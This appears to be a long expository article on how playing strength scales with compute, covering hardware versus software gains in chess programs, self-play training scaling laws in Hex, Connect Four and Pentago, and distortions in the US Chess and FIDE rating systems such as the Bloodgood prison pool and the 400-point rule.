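Estimates of hardware's share of the improvement in chess programs range from 23 per cent for Rebel to 88 per cent on Thompson's reading. Some of this disagreement comes from the length of the period studied rather than from errors. Hippke found that software's share grew from about 50 per cent over ten years to about 78 per cent over 25. He attributed this to diminishing returns and concluded that no fixed percentage could be a good answer.

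A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years, that the first doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds 12 per cent less than the one before, and that programmers add a constant 25 points a year. Hardware supplies 67 per cent of the yearly gain at the start, 36 per cent after 20 years and 13 per cent after 40. Programmers account for most of the later progress, even though they have become no more productive, because the gain from hardware has shrunk.

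Converting software gains into computing power makes the effect larger. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research output, converts a gain of ΔE rating points into a software factor of exp(ΔE/143), or 99 points per doubling. Under this rule, the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 equals a factor of 14 if it is 379 points and 83 if it is 631. Hippke's direct measurement of 32 lies between them. But if a doubling adds only 50 points, as may happen at longer time controls, the same gaps become factors of about 190 and 6,300.

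This sensitivity may help explain a much larger estimate. In *Software vs hardware* (2022), a forum member reports a Stockfish developer's view that versions from 2010 or 2011 would need more than 4,000 times as long to match the analysis of 2022, with software accounting for a factor of 400 and hardware for a factor of 10. The post gives no match results to support the factor of 400.

The software gains are real despite the flat curve. Christiano observed that nobody can simply scale up an old program to modern strength. But he judged hardware several times more important than software for reaching the level of 1995, because modern computers would have cut the cost of winning that year's championship by far more than a factor of 1,000, while modern software would have cut it by a factor of 50. Rating gaps between top programs also shrink with longer thinking time, as they did between Stockfish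 9 and Stockfish 18, so comparing programs in fast games can overstate how much software contributes in slow ones.

### From chess to AI progress

Christiano and Grace wanted to know how quickly AI systems might improve if much more research, perhaps by AI itself, went into their software. Chess offers a long record and a consistent measure of progress. Hippke took his results as a reply to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In Hippke's summary, Sutton argues that growth in computing brings gains of orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms add a factor of two or less. A 32-fold gain from software in eight years is hard to reconcile with that summary, at least for chess.

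Programs that play on equal hardware may still have had unequal computing during development. A contributor to *The future of computer chess* noted that programmers can now test changes to an old program's evaluation about 1,000 times faster than its author could. Faster computers therefore lead to better software, but a test on equal hardware attributes all of that improvement to the programmers. In August 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network for evaluating positions, and *Estimating Idea Production* shows a jump in Stockfish's software efficiency that year. Training such a network takes computing that is not counted in the program's thinking time during a game. This is partly why Christiano preferred Stockfish 8 for his comparison.

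Memory raises a similar problem. Another post in *The future of computer chess* argues, with some irony, that an advance that does not fit into the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer may count as hardware progress. It also claims that Stockfish beats the 2005 program Fruit 2.1 with one thousandth of Fruit's time, but the version number and date it gives do not match.

Someone familiar with Go programs objected to Christiano's experiment. KataGo, which uses a trained network, played at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it examined a single continuation per move, while old programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The writer concluded that most of the progress came from networks that new hardware had made practical, and that the experiment would miss it. Christiano answered that improvements to networks and to older search methods might still follow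 similar patterns, and that evidence from several fields would be better than none.

Another critic thought chess was a biased choice because selecting a game with decades of slow, steady progress rules out sudden breakthroughs, while some other problems went from impossible to easy within a few years. Christiano replied that he knew of very few cases in which one discovery had saved an enormous amount of computing on a problem people already cared about. A commenter pointed to a similar test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), who ran 20-year-old and modern programs for solving logic problems on each other's hardware and found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

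None of these tests measures how much work the software gains required. Grace found this work much harder to measure than its results, since a lone programmer may borrow ideas from a large community. Christiano offered a separate prize for estimates of the total investment in chess programs. *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of tests completed each day on Stockfish's public testing platform as a proxy for this work. That number depends on donated computer time as well as human ideas, so it cannot be used to estimate how much faster chess software would have improved with twice as many programmers.

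## Hex, Connect Four and Pentago: strength predicted from training compute

The programs in the earlier cases used most of their computing power while choosing a move. A program that learns from its own games also uses computing power beforehand, in training. Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, measured how strength grows with this training compute. They used board games small enough for other programs to play perfectly or almost perfectly, which gave the rating scale a fixed top.

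### How a program learns from its own games

The method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a value, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and a probability for each legal move. A tree search then extends one line of play at a time. At each position it adds the average value found so far after each move to a bonus, which is larger for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried, and follows the move with the highest total. In a match, the program usually plays the move that the search tried most often.

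The program plays better with the search than the network would alone, and training uses this difference. The program plays many games against itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its values better match the actual results and its probabilities better match how often the search tried each move. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that self-play orders the examples from easy to hard.

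Neumann and Gros calculate training compute as

C = S × D × T × F

where S is the number of adjustments to the network, D the number of new positions played before each adjustment, T the number of search steps per move and F the number of arithmetic operations in one evaluation by the network. The compute per move in a later match is only T × F, and a tester can change T after training. A program can therefore owe its strength to long training or to a large search during the match, and researchers have to measure the two effects separately.

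### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair for the same board size play 1,024 games, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. Training took only about 500 hours on a single type of graphics card.

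Jones could fix the top of the scale because the program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He gave perfect play a rating of zero. The first player can always win at Hex, so two perfect players who swap colours after each game each win half their games, and nobody can do better than that against a perfect player. The best networks matched MoHex over 128 games. In chess, by contrast, estimates of a perfect program's rating differ by more than 1,000 points.

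For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. He fitted these best ratings with

rating = 510 × log10 C − 430 × n − 4400

where n is the length of the board's side. The rating cannot fall below the level of random play, 570 − 270 × n, or rise above zero. The formula gives these values:

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute at which the rating starts to rise | Compute for perfect play |
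|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

Each extra row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones writes that each row also adds 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play and quadruples the compute needed for any improvement, but his fitted values are 270 points and a factor of two. The fitted values are probably correct, since he elsewhere puts the gap on the 9×9 board at 2,000 points.

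When Jones fitted the formula only to the smaller boards, it predicted the curves for the larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly with each board he added.

Jones was concerned that a single rating per network might misrepresent the results, so he also rated each snapshot from 64,000 games against one top network. The curves kept their shape, but the slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, and each extra row required almost ten times the compute instead of seven. This check is less reliable for weak networks. For a player rated 2,000 points below the top network, the expected-score formula predicts one win in 100,000 games (Jones writes one in a million), so a random player would probably not win any of its 64,000.

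All these ratings come from searches of 64 steps per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones also tried searches of 1 to 512 steps. A program trained with ten times the compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the compute per move, until the search was down to a single step. Ten times the training compute adds 510 points, so ten times the compute per move adds about 430, or 130 per doubling. Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less extra compute during a match than in training, since a search needs to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. This trade-off favours longer training for a program that will play many games, because the training is done only once.

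### From a straight line to a power law

Jones's slope of 510 points per tenfold increase is 154 points per doubling. Such a line is equivalent to a power law for Bradley–Terry strength, and the exponent follows from the slope. Suppose that a rating R rises by g points with each doubling of compute:

R = a + g × log2 C

Since the strength γ is 10^(R/400),

γ = 10^(a/400) × 10^(g × log2 C / 400)

The first factor is a constant, k. Since log2 C equals log10 C divided by log10 2, the second factor is C raised to the power g/(400 × log10 2), which gives

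γ = k × C^α, where α = g / 120.4

When two such players meet, k cancels out. The expected score of a player with compute C₁ against one with compute C₂ is

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

A program's advantage over its opponent depends only on the ratio of their training compute. A program with twice its opponent's compute has the same advantage whether both trained for an hour or for a year.

| Gain per doubling | Exponent α | Expected score with twice the compute | Compute needed to double strength |
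|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 57% | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 0.83 | 64% | 2.3 times |
| 120 | 1.00 | 67% | 2 times |
| 154 (Hex) | 1.28 | 71% | 1.7 times |

At 120 rating points per doubling, strength is proportional to compute. A player with ten times the compute is ten times as strong and is expected to score 10 points out of 11 against the weaker player. At 50 rating points per doubling, ten times the compute makes a player only 2.6 times as strong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same conversion to contrast playing strength, which rises with compute, with the falling error rates in most other scaling laws.

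Jones summarised his slope by saying that an agent with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the games. That win rate implies a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the fitted slope is 510. As the table shows, at the fitted slope an agent with twice the compute wins 71 per cent of the games, and 1.7 times the compute is enough to win two thirds.

### Connect Four, Pentago and the best size of network

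Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. The networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and Neumann and Gros did each training run six times from different random starts. The matches included 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

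In Connect Four and Pentago, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55, or 66 points per doubling. Once every network had trained until further training added little, strength also followed a power law in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The exponents were 0.88 and 0.87 respectively, or about 105 points per doubling of parameters.

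Together, the two laws determine how large a network should be for a given training budget. With the best choice of size, strength grows as C^0.55. With unlimited training, it grows as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters. If a network of the best size always reaches the same fraction of the strength it would have after unlimited training, then N^0.88 is proportional to C^0.55, so the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should have about four times as many parameters and play about 2.4 times as many training positions. The best network sizes in the experiment followed this prediction closely.

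By this rule, the original AlphaZero network was too small for its training compute, and one up to 100 times larger might have become stronger with the same compute. Neumann and Gros offer this only as a possibility, since chess and Go are much larger games and AlphaZero used a different type of network. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate a position. When all Connect Four players had the same compute per move, the larger networks searched less, and beyond a certain size their ratings stopped following the upward trend.

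As in Hex, the top of the scale was known. A solver plays Connect Four perfectly, and the networks' ratings stayed on the line until they came within about 10 points of the solver's. For Pentago, the benchmark was the best trained player, given ten times its usual search and a four-terabyte database of optimal moves for the first part of the game, so its play was nearly perfect, but not certainly so. The curves for Houdini and other chess programs bent gradually, but those experiments varied the compute per move, not the training compute.

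Self-play can exaggerate gains in chess, so Neumann and Gros also rated the Connect Four networks using only games against versions of the solver that made random errors. They weakened the solver because the worst network was almost 1,200 points below it and several networks never won a game against it, which gives no finite rating. The exponent for network size stayed almost the same, so the straight line is not just a product of similar networks playing one another.

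It is unclear why doubling the compute added 154 points in Hex but only 66 in the other two games. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be the type of game, or that Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. They also kept nearly all training settings at standard values, and warn that tuning them could change the exponents. The agreement between Connect Four and Pentago is therefore weak evidence that a single constant applies to board games in general.

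### Drawing from a pool of strategies

Jones noticed that a simple game, which he credits to Christiano, also gives a player with twice the compute a two-thirds chance of winning. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute. Jones suggested that a Hex program might likewise have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. He would treat the match as a coincidence until someone found the same behaviour in other games.

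The later results count against this explanation, which requires an exponent of exactly 1. The measured exponents are about 1.3 for Hex and 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. The explanation could still fit these results if the number of independent strategies grew faster than compute in Hex and slower in the other two games, but then it would no longer predict the slope.

The model is still a useful standard of comparison. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove that keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the distribution of their quality. They compared this with four systems in which a language model works on a programming or research problem over many steps, and rated each system by its best solution so far. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at first, probably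 because they could build on earlier attempts. In the combined results, all four gained less than 400 with the largest budgets, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the compute.

### Common positions and the cases where larger networks fail

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) tried to explain the power laws by how often each position occurs. Under Zipf's law, first known from word counts, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Positions in the programs' training games followed a similar law, with frequency inversely proportional to rank raised to a power of about 0.8 to 1.

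A game's branching explains most of this. If players choose at random among b moves at every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, there are b^d positions after d moves, and each occurs on average once in b^d games. A position's frequency is then roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Frequency falls in steps as rank increases, but the rules of real games and players' preferences smooth out the steps.

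A theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues provides the next part of the explanation. It proposes that a network learns tasks in order of frequency and that each task takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. A larger network can learn more of the rare tasks, so its error falls as a power of its size. The Connect Four networks behaved somewhat like this. Their error in estimating the result was smallest for the most common positions, rose steadily for rarer ones, and was lower overall in larger networks. Difficulty cannot explain why the error was smallest for common positions, because these come early in the game and take a solver much longer to work out.

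A second experiment changed how often positions occurred by making the programs choose their moves less randomly. The programs then visited fewer positions, and the frequency curve became steeper for the rarer ones. The exponent that links network size to strength also changed, even though the programs remained just as likely to find the best move in a given position. Neumann and Gros conclude that the frequencies affect the exponent.

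However, the theory does not predict its value. If frequency falls as rank to the power a, the error should fall as network size to the power a − 1. The measured values of a lie between 0.75 and 1.05, which would mean little or no improvement with size. The formula also concerns evaluation errors, and nobody has derived playing strength from these. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that a complete model is still missing.

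The theory is more helpful in explaining failures. In Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength grew with network size up to a point, then declined. The same happened in checkers. Oware networks with other training settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by reaching the limit of perfect play.

In both games, players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games end in the same few positions. There are only 1,728 ways to arrange three seeds on an Oware board. These endings are among the most common positions in training, but they matter little because search can solve them even with a poor network. The larger Oware networks evaluated endings better than the smaller ones did, but early positions worse. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell during training and then rose.

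This account predicts trouble in games that narrow to a few common endings, and less trouble in Connect Four, Pentago, Go and chess, where games usually end with many possible arrangements of pieces. But removing late positions from training did not fix the Oware networks. In their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros had blamed the program for giving the network the Oware board as whole numbers instead of yes-or-no entries. The evidence for the newer explanation is also weaker in checkers, where the endings stand out less clearly in the frequency curve.

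### Tests from 2026 and chess without search

In the closest recent replication, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two single-player games, the shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. To rate the networks, they had each pair play the same 1,024 levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win. For every tenfold increase in training compute, ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, or 73 and 67 points per doubling. Both are close to the 66 points per doubling for Connect Four.

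They also tested the line well beyond the data they had fitted it to. With ten times the compute, the prediction was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 44 too low in Craftax. With 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both. These errors are small compared with a predicted gain of more than 440 points, but two errors in the same direction may mean that actual results are starting to fall below the line. In one range of Craftax compute budgets, a smaller network also overtook a larger one before falling behind again. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every environment.

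In chess, the gain from extra compute per move shrinks as compute grows, even for a network trained by self-play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for such a network without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, or 41 per doubling. The four earlier tenfold increases added an average of 364 points each, counting play without search as one search. Jones's exchange rate between training and search may therefore hold only over the range he tested.

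In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained three chess networks to play without search by reproducing Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. *CHSM8* (2026) later rated the same networks in a different pool.

| Parameters | Rating, Ruoss and colleagues | Rating, *CHSM8* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 ± 18 | 2321 ± 17 |
| 136 million | 2259 ± 16 | 2431 ± 21 |
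| 270 million | 2299 ± 15 | 2418 ± 21 |

Different anchors can explain why the networks' ratings differ between the two pools, but not why the gaps between networks differ. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points in one pool and 110 in the other, and the last doubling added 40 points in one and nothing measurable in the other. An exponent fitted to these networks would therefore depend on their opponents. The networks also learned from Stockfish instead of self-play, so the results do not directly contradict the scaling laws for Connect Four and Pentago.

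Network design matters as well as size. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) added more than 100 points to Leela Chess Zero with a new design that treats each square of the board as a separate input. At 66 points per doubling of training compute, the same gain would require about three times the compute, although nobody has measured that rate for Leela.

A searchless network's rating depends even more on its opponents. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network built by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which uses 2374 as the anchor for another searchless network, warns that such a figure is comparable only with ratings from games between programs.

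## The US Chess and FIDE scales at the top

The chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s were rated on scales built for people, which are least reliable for the strongest players. In the University at Buffalo notes, 31 players have ratings of 2700 or higher, four of them above 2800, and the 100th player in the world is at 2638. A player near the top therefore has few opponents of similar strength and keeps meeting the same ones. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura rose to within 23 points of Magnus Carlsen in 2025, playing almost exclusively in top events, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025).

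When two players with the same K meet, one gains what the other loses, so games within the top group change individual ratings but not the group's average. Apart from players joining or leaving, only games against outsiders can correct the group's overall level, and those games are few and lopsided. If the group played 200 games a year against players 300 points lower, a year's results would determine the gap only to within about 34 points, ignoring draws.

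### Rules made for the whole population

The US Chess rules apply to both beginners and grandmasters. For a player's first eight games, Glickman and Doan use a "special" formula that replaces the expected-score curve with a straight line. The expected score rises evenly from 0 against an opponent rated 400 points higher to 1 against an opponent rated 400 points lower. The new rating is the one at which the player's expected total score equals the actual total. A newcomer who wins every game therefore gets a rating 400 points above the strongest opponent's, up to a maximum of 2700.

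According to Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* (2026), the committee considered raising this cap to 2800 because a few strong newcomers might deserve it. It kept 2700 after tests showed that the change would affect very few players. In at least one case, a player's rating had already risen to an implausible level after one freak result and then fallen sharply, and a higher cap would have risked more of this. Grandmasters who arrive with a FIDE rating avoid the cap, because the federation converts that rating and treats it as ten games of experience.

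A US Chess rating stays provisional for 25 games, but the ordinary update rule applies from the ninth game. For anyone above 2355, the effective number of earlier games can reach its maximum of 50, which makes K about 14 in a six-game event. At that K, a grandmaster whose rating is 100 points too low needs about 34 games against equal opponents to recover half the difference. At FIDE's K of 10, it takes about 48. In faster events, with 30 to 65 minutes a side, US Chess cuts K to a quarter for players above 2500, and the same correction takes about 135 games.

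Players who do much better than expected also receive bonus points. If K × (actual score − expected score) exceeds 10√m in an event of m games, the player receives the excess again as a bonus. In a six-game event the threshold is 24.5 points. An established player rated 1000 has a K of about 46 and crosses the threshold by scoring just over half a point more than expected, while a player rated 2600 has to exceed the expected score by 1.7 points. This is impossible against opponents rated 400 points lower, because the expected score is already 5.45 out of 6. Bonus points therefore enter the pool mostly at the bottom and reach the top only when players move up the scale with them.

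Rating floors also affect the top indirectly. An established player's ordinary floor is 200 to 300 points below their peak rating but never above 2100, so it doesn't protect a grandmaster's own rating. However, a player who has kept a rating above 2200 for 300 games earns a floor of 2200. If that player declines to 1900 strength, a grandmaster rated 2500 gains 2.2 points for beating them, instead of the 0.4 points the win would bring if their rating were accurate. The loser is already at the floor and loses nothing, so the win adds points to the pool.

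Draws further slow rating changes at the top. Glickman's web page *US Chess Ratings* links to an analysis of 1997 games between players within 100 points of each other, which found that draws were more frequent at higher ratings. A draw between equally rated players changes neither rating. Glickman told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that systems that count a draw as half a win may produce "stagnant ratings", especially for elite players. In his new model, the probability of a draw depends on the players' strength.

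### Why favourites score less than the formula predicts

Glickman also found that the expected-score formula consistently overestimates the favourite's score. His survey *A Comprehensive Guide to Chess Ratings*, discussed in *Do You Want to Know a Secret* (2018), attributes this to uncertainty in the ratings.

Two players with 25 games each have ratings with standard errors of about 70 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 100. If the ratings are 300 points apart, the formula predicts that the favourite will score 84.9 per cent. But if the true gap is equally likely to be 200 or 400 points, the favourite's expected score is the average of 76.0 and 90.9 per cent. That is 83.4 per cent, which the formula predicts for a gap of 281 points. The average is lower because the curve flattens as the gap widens, so a gap 100 points smaller lowers the expected score more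 than a gap 100 points larger raises it.

Selection adds to the error because the players at the top of a rating list include more who have recently been lucky than unlucky. If true strengths in a pool have a standard deviation of 200 points and ratings have a random error of 70, the best estimate of the true difference between two players rated 300 points apart is 267 points.

A different curve doesn't quite solve the problem. *Do You Want to Know a Secret* considers averaging the original curve over possible rating errors, which lowers it for favourites. But the new curve has the same general shape, and it will also be too high for favourites if someone treats uncertain ratings as exact. The article states this as a law: "All simple and elegant prediction models are overconfident."

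In *The Elo rating system*, a ChessBase article about correcting the printed table, Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who advises FIDE, used FIDE's historical results to examine the same question for that table. Glickman's own remedy is to track the uncertainty. His Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a rating and a "ratings deviation", which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman writes in *Glicko-Boost* that the ratings of players with a large deviation usually change a lot, while their opponents' ratings move less. In February 2024, the US Chess committee proposed calculating a measure of each player's variability, and *US Chess Ratings* lists the proposal as still under review.

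A leading player is nearly always the favourite against anyone outside the top group. If the formula overestimates how well favourites will score, leading players lose rating points on average in these games, so they have a reason to avoid such opponents. If they do, the top group becomes even more isolated.

### Claude Bloodgood's closed pool

An extreme case of isolation occurred in a Virginia prison. Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murdering his mother, had been a strong club player and the rating statistician of the Virginia Chess Federation. According to Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, his USCF rating was 1873 in 1978. It was 2386 on the annual list for 1993, although federation records contain no games for him in between. Rated tournaments resumed in the prison in early 1994, and over the next five years he played 3,174 games in 699 tournaments.

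Sources give different peaks for Bloodgood's rating. The annual list for 1996 shows 2712, the database page *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* and the publisher's synopsis of *The Tactical Grob* at Blackwell's give 2702, and some accounts give 2789 in June 1996. These can all be right, since his rating changed after every tournament and an annual list records it only once. Most accounts rank him second in the United States behind Gata Kamsky, though one recollection of a magazine report puts him around twelfth. Virginia players who had played him over the board told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700 than a 2700.

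Bloodgood won over 91 per cent of his rated games, according to *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*. A score of 91 per cent corresponds to a lead of 402 points over the average opponent, so his fellow prisoners had to average about 2300 for him to hold 2702. Grinberg notes that several of them had master ratings. The rating gaps between prisoners may therefore have been roughly right, while the whole pool was rated something like 800 to 1,000 points too high.

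The synopsis describes the usual accusation that Bloodgood and his friends deliberately lost to each new prisoner, who then lost the points back to everyone. Its writer once shared this suspicion but came to think such a crude scheme would not have worked with so many players.

Bloodgood could have risen from 2386 to 2712 without anyone losing deliberately. The old provisional formula in effect credited a newcomer with the opponent's rating plus 400 for a win and minus 400 for a loss, then averaged the results. A beginner who lost every game to players rated 2300 therefore received a rating of 1900. At a K of 16, the lowest value then in use, each win over a player 400 points lower brought 1.45 points. Bloodgood would have needed about 225 wins over such newcomers, and he played fourteen times that many games, provided that newcomers' initial ratings rose along with his.

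Under the formula, a player's rating could even rise after a loss. Suppose a newcomer with ten games and a rating of 1500 loses to a player rated 2500. The loss counts as 2100, and the average rises to 1555. This arithmetic shows that the rules could have inflated ratings even in an honest pool, but not that Bloodgood was honest. He maintained that he had done nothing wrong and blamed the way the USCF ran its system. Grinberg thinks he probably used his knowledge of that system to raise his own rating and those of other inmates.

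The federation had reason to act because it chose players for the US Championship by rating. US Chess' *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996) set the criterion as the average of a player's current rating and twelve-month peak, and required at least ten recent games. The same minutes report growing abuse of "private" round robins, in which players at their floors supplied someone else with rating points. The board abolished floors below 1400 and barred players from gaining points in a match or round robin against an opponent at the floor.

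In August 1996 the Ratings Committee put three motions to the delegates, which US Chess printed in its *Advance Agenda for the 1996 USCF Board of Delegates Meeting* (1996). The motions would bar prison members from the Top 50 lists, treat a prisoner's rating as based on a single game once the player became a regular member, and lower rating floors by 100 points. According to Lieberman's *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (1996), the delegates excluded prison ratings from the Top 50 lists and from invitations, and lowered the floors. They also withdrew February's rule about gaining points from players at their floors. Two days later the board made it impossible to gain points by losing, and allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating on the committee's recommendation.

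None of these documents names Bloodgood. The connection comes from Grinberg, who reports that the federation opened an investigation when it realised it might have to invite a convicted murderer to the national championship. Bloodgood was never invited, and his rating was still 2639 when he died in 2001.

Current rules would make his climb harder through matches and, to a lesser extent, through tournaments. US Chess rates a match only if both players have established ratings within 400 points of each other, and a player can gain at most 50 points from one match and 200 from all matches in three years. These limits depend on software to enforce them, and US Chess found in 2025 that its system did not follow the written rules on matches involving players without established ratings.

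### Inflation, deflation and the drift between federations

US Chess (2024) reports that ratings generally fell from the mid-1990s to 2000 and attributes this to the 100-point cut in rating floors, which removed a source of new points without replacing it. Glickman and Ken Sloan plotted the ratings of players aged 35 to 45, whose strength should be fairly steady, and found that these ratings generally declined during the 1990s.

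Another cause was that school players were improving faster than their ratings rose, as US Chess explained in 1997. An adult who loses to a child rated 1200 but playing like a 1500 loses more points than he should. When this happens often, adults' ratings fall even though they play as well as before. The committee responded with bonus points, which raise the child's rating faster. A second round of calculation then treats the adult as having lost to a stronger opponent.

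Since the new system began in 2001, US Chess has changed the bonus threshold seven times. It raised the multiplier from 12 to 14 in 2017 to combat what it called "uncontrolled inflation", then lowered it to 12 in 2023 and 10 in 2025. Glickman (2024) reported in *US Chess Ratings Workshop* that ratings were still deflating. By 2026 he saw a modest rebound, but ratings remained below the committee's target, their level in late 1997, and the gap between the lower and upper ends of the pool may have been widening. The committee judges the level mainly by ordinary players aged 35 to 45, which is sensible for a national system but does little to check the ratings of a few dozen grandmasters.

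The more common complaint about FIDE's scale has been inflation at the top. Wall (2020), in *The Ratings of Chessplayers*, suggests that it came from the way newcomers entered the list. When FIDE began publishing official ratings in 1971, it calculated them only above 2000, so a newcomer was listed only after an unusually good start. Newcomers' first ratings were therefore too high on average, and when they later lost, the extra points went to their opponents. This is plausible, but Wall doesn't measure the effect.

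Regan tested the claim with intrinsic performance ratings and found that the relation between rating and accuracy at the top had stayed stable from the late 1970s to 2012. If ratings had inflated by 100 points, players rated 2700 in 2012 would have played about as accurately as players rated 2600 in the late 1970s. His finding is better evidence than the number of players above 2700, which also rises when more people play well.

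Regan's evidence also has a weakness, because players now prepare openings with computers far beyond the eight moves he leaves out, and they may have learned to choose moves that programs rate highly. Both would raise their measured accuracy and could hide some inflation. Still, these effects could hide inflation of 100 points or more only if they had cancelled it almost exactly for 30 years. A drift of 20 or 30 points is much harder to exclude.

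A small drift in ratings can noticeably change the number of players above 2700. The University at Buffalo notes report that this number fell from over 50 before the pandemic to 31, and raise deflation as a possible cause. The 31st player is rated near 2700 and the 100th is rated 2638, so the number of players above a given rating grows by about 2 per cent for each point that rating is lowered. A drop of 25 points in everyone's rating would therefore explain the whole decline.

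Deflation lower down was large enough for FIDE to intervene. On Sonas's advice it raised ratings below 2000 on 1 March 2024 by

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

A player rated 1900 gained 40 points, and a player rated 1000 gained 400. According to *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players*, the change affected about 350,000 people, or 85 per cent of all players, and none of the nearly 70,000 above 2000. The change kept everyone in the same order but reduced the gaps between players below 2000 to 60 per cent of their former size.

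The conversion between the two federations' ratings had to change on the same day. US Chess now stretches FIDE ratings below 2000 by a factor of 1.57, which nearly reverses FIDE's compression. At the top, Hans Berliner's 1990 conversion turned a FIDE rating of 2592 into about 2690, and the current formula turns it into 2664. If his conversion was accurate, the two scales have moved about 25 points closer at that level.

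The two scales can drift apart because only players active in both pools connect them, and at times US Chess has given even those players' FIDE results little weight. In 1996 it reduced K for FIDE results from 8 to 2, as long as the results arrived no more than twice a year (US Chess, *Proceedings of the 05/96 USCF Policy Board Meeting*, 1996). If that K worked as usual, a grandmaster who scored 3 points more than expected in nine games abroad gained 6 US Chess rating points. Under the current rules, the same result would add about 51 points, including the bonus.

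### The 400-point rule

FIDE has long counted any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so the stronger player's expected score in the printed table never exceeds 92 per cent. This partly protects favourites from the formula's overestimate of their scores, but it overcorrects at large gaps. A grandmaster who scores 98 per cent against much weaker opponents gains points from them indefinitely.

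*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* describes FIDE's repeated changes to the cap. Until the end of 2021, the cap applied to every game. From January 2022, a player could benefit from it only once per tournament, in the game with the largest rating gap. FIDE restored it for all games in March 2024. Since 1 October 2025, it has applied only to players rated below 2650. For players rated 2650 or above, FIDE's published rule is that "the difference between ratings shall be used in all cases".

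FIDE cited fairness and the integrity of the ratings, and said the change would affect about 70 grandmasters. It did not name a player in its announcement, but *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* links the change to Nakamura's attempt to qualify for the Candidates Tournament. He needed 40 rated games, and in September 2025 he played some of them at the state championships of Louisiana and Iowa. He won all 11 games there against opponents rated no higher than 2250, gaining 0.8 points per win, or 8.8 in all.

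The table shows how many rating points a player rated 2800 gains or loses against one rated 2200, with K = 10. In the printed table, the expected score is 0.92 for a gap of 400 points and 0.98 for a gap of 600.

| Result for the stronger player | With the 400-point cap | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Draw | −4.2 | −4.8 |
| Loss | −9.2 | −9.8 |

With the cap, just over five wins make up for a draw, and without it, 24 are needed.

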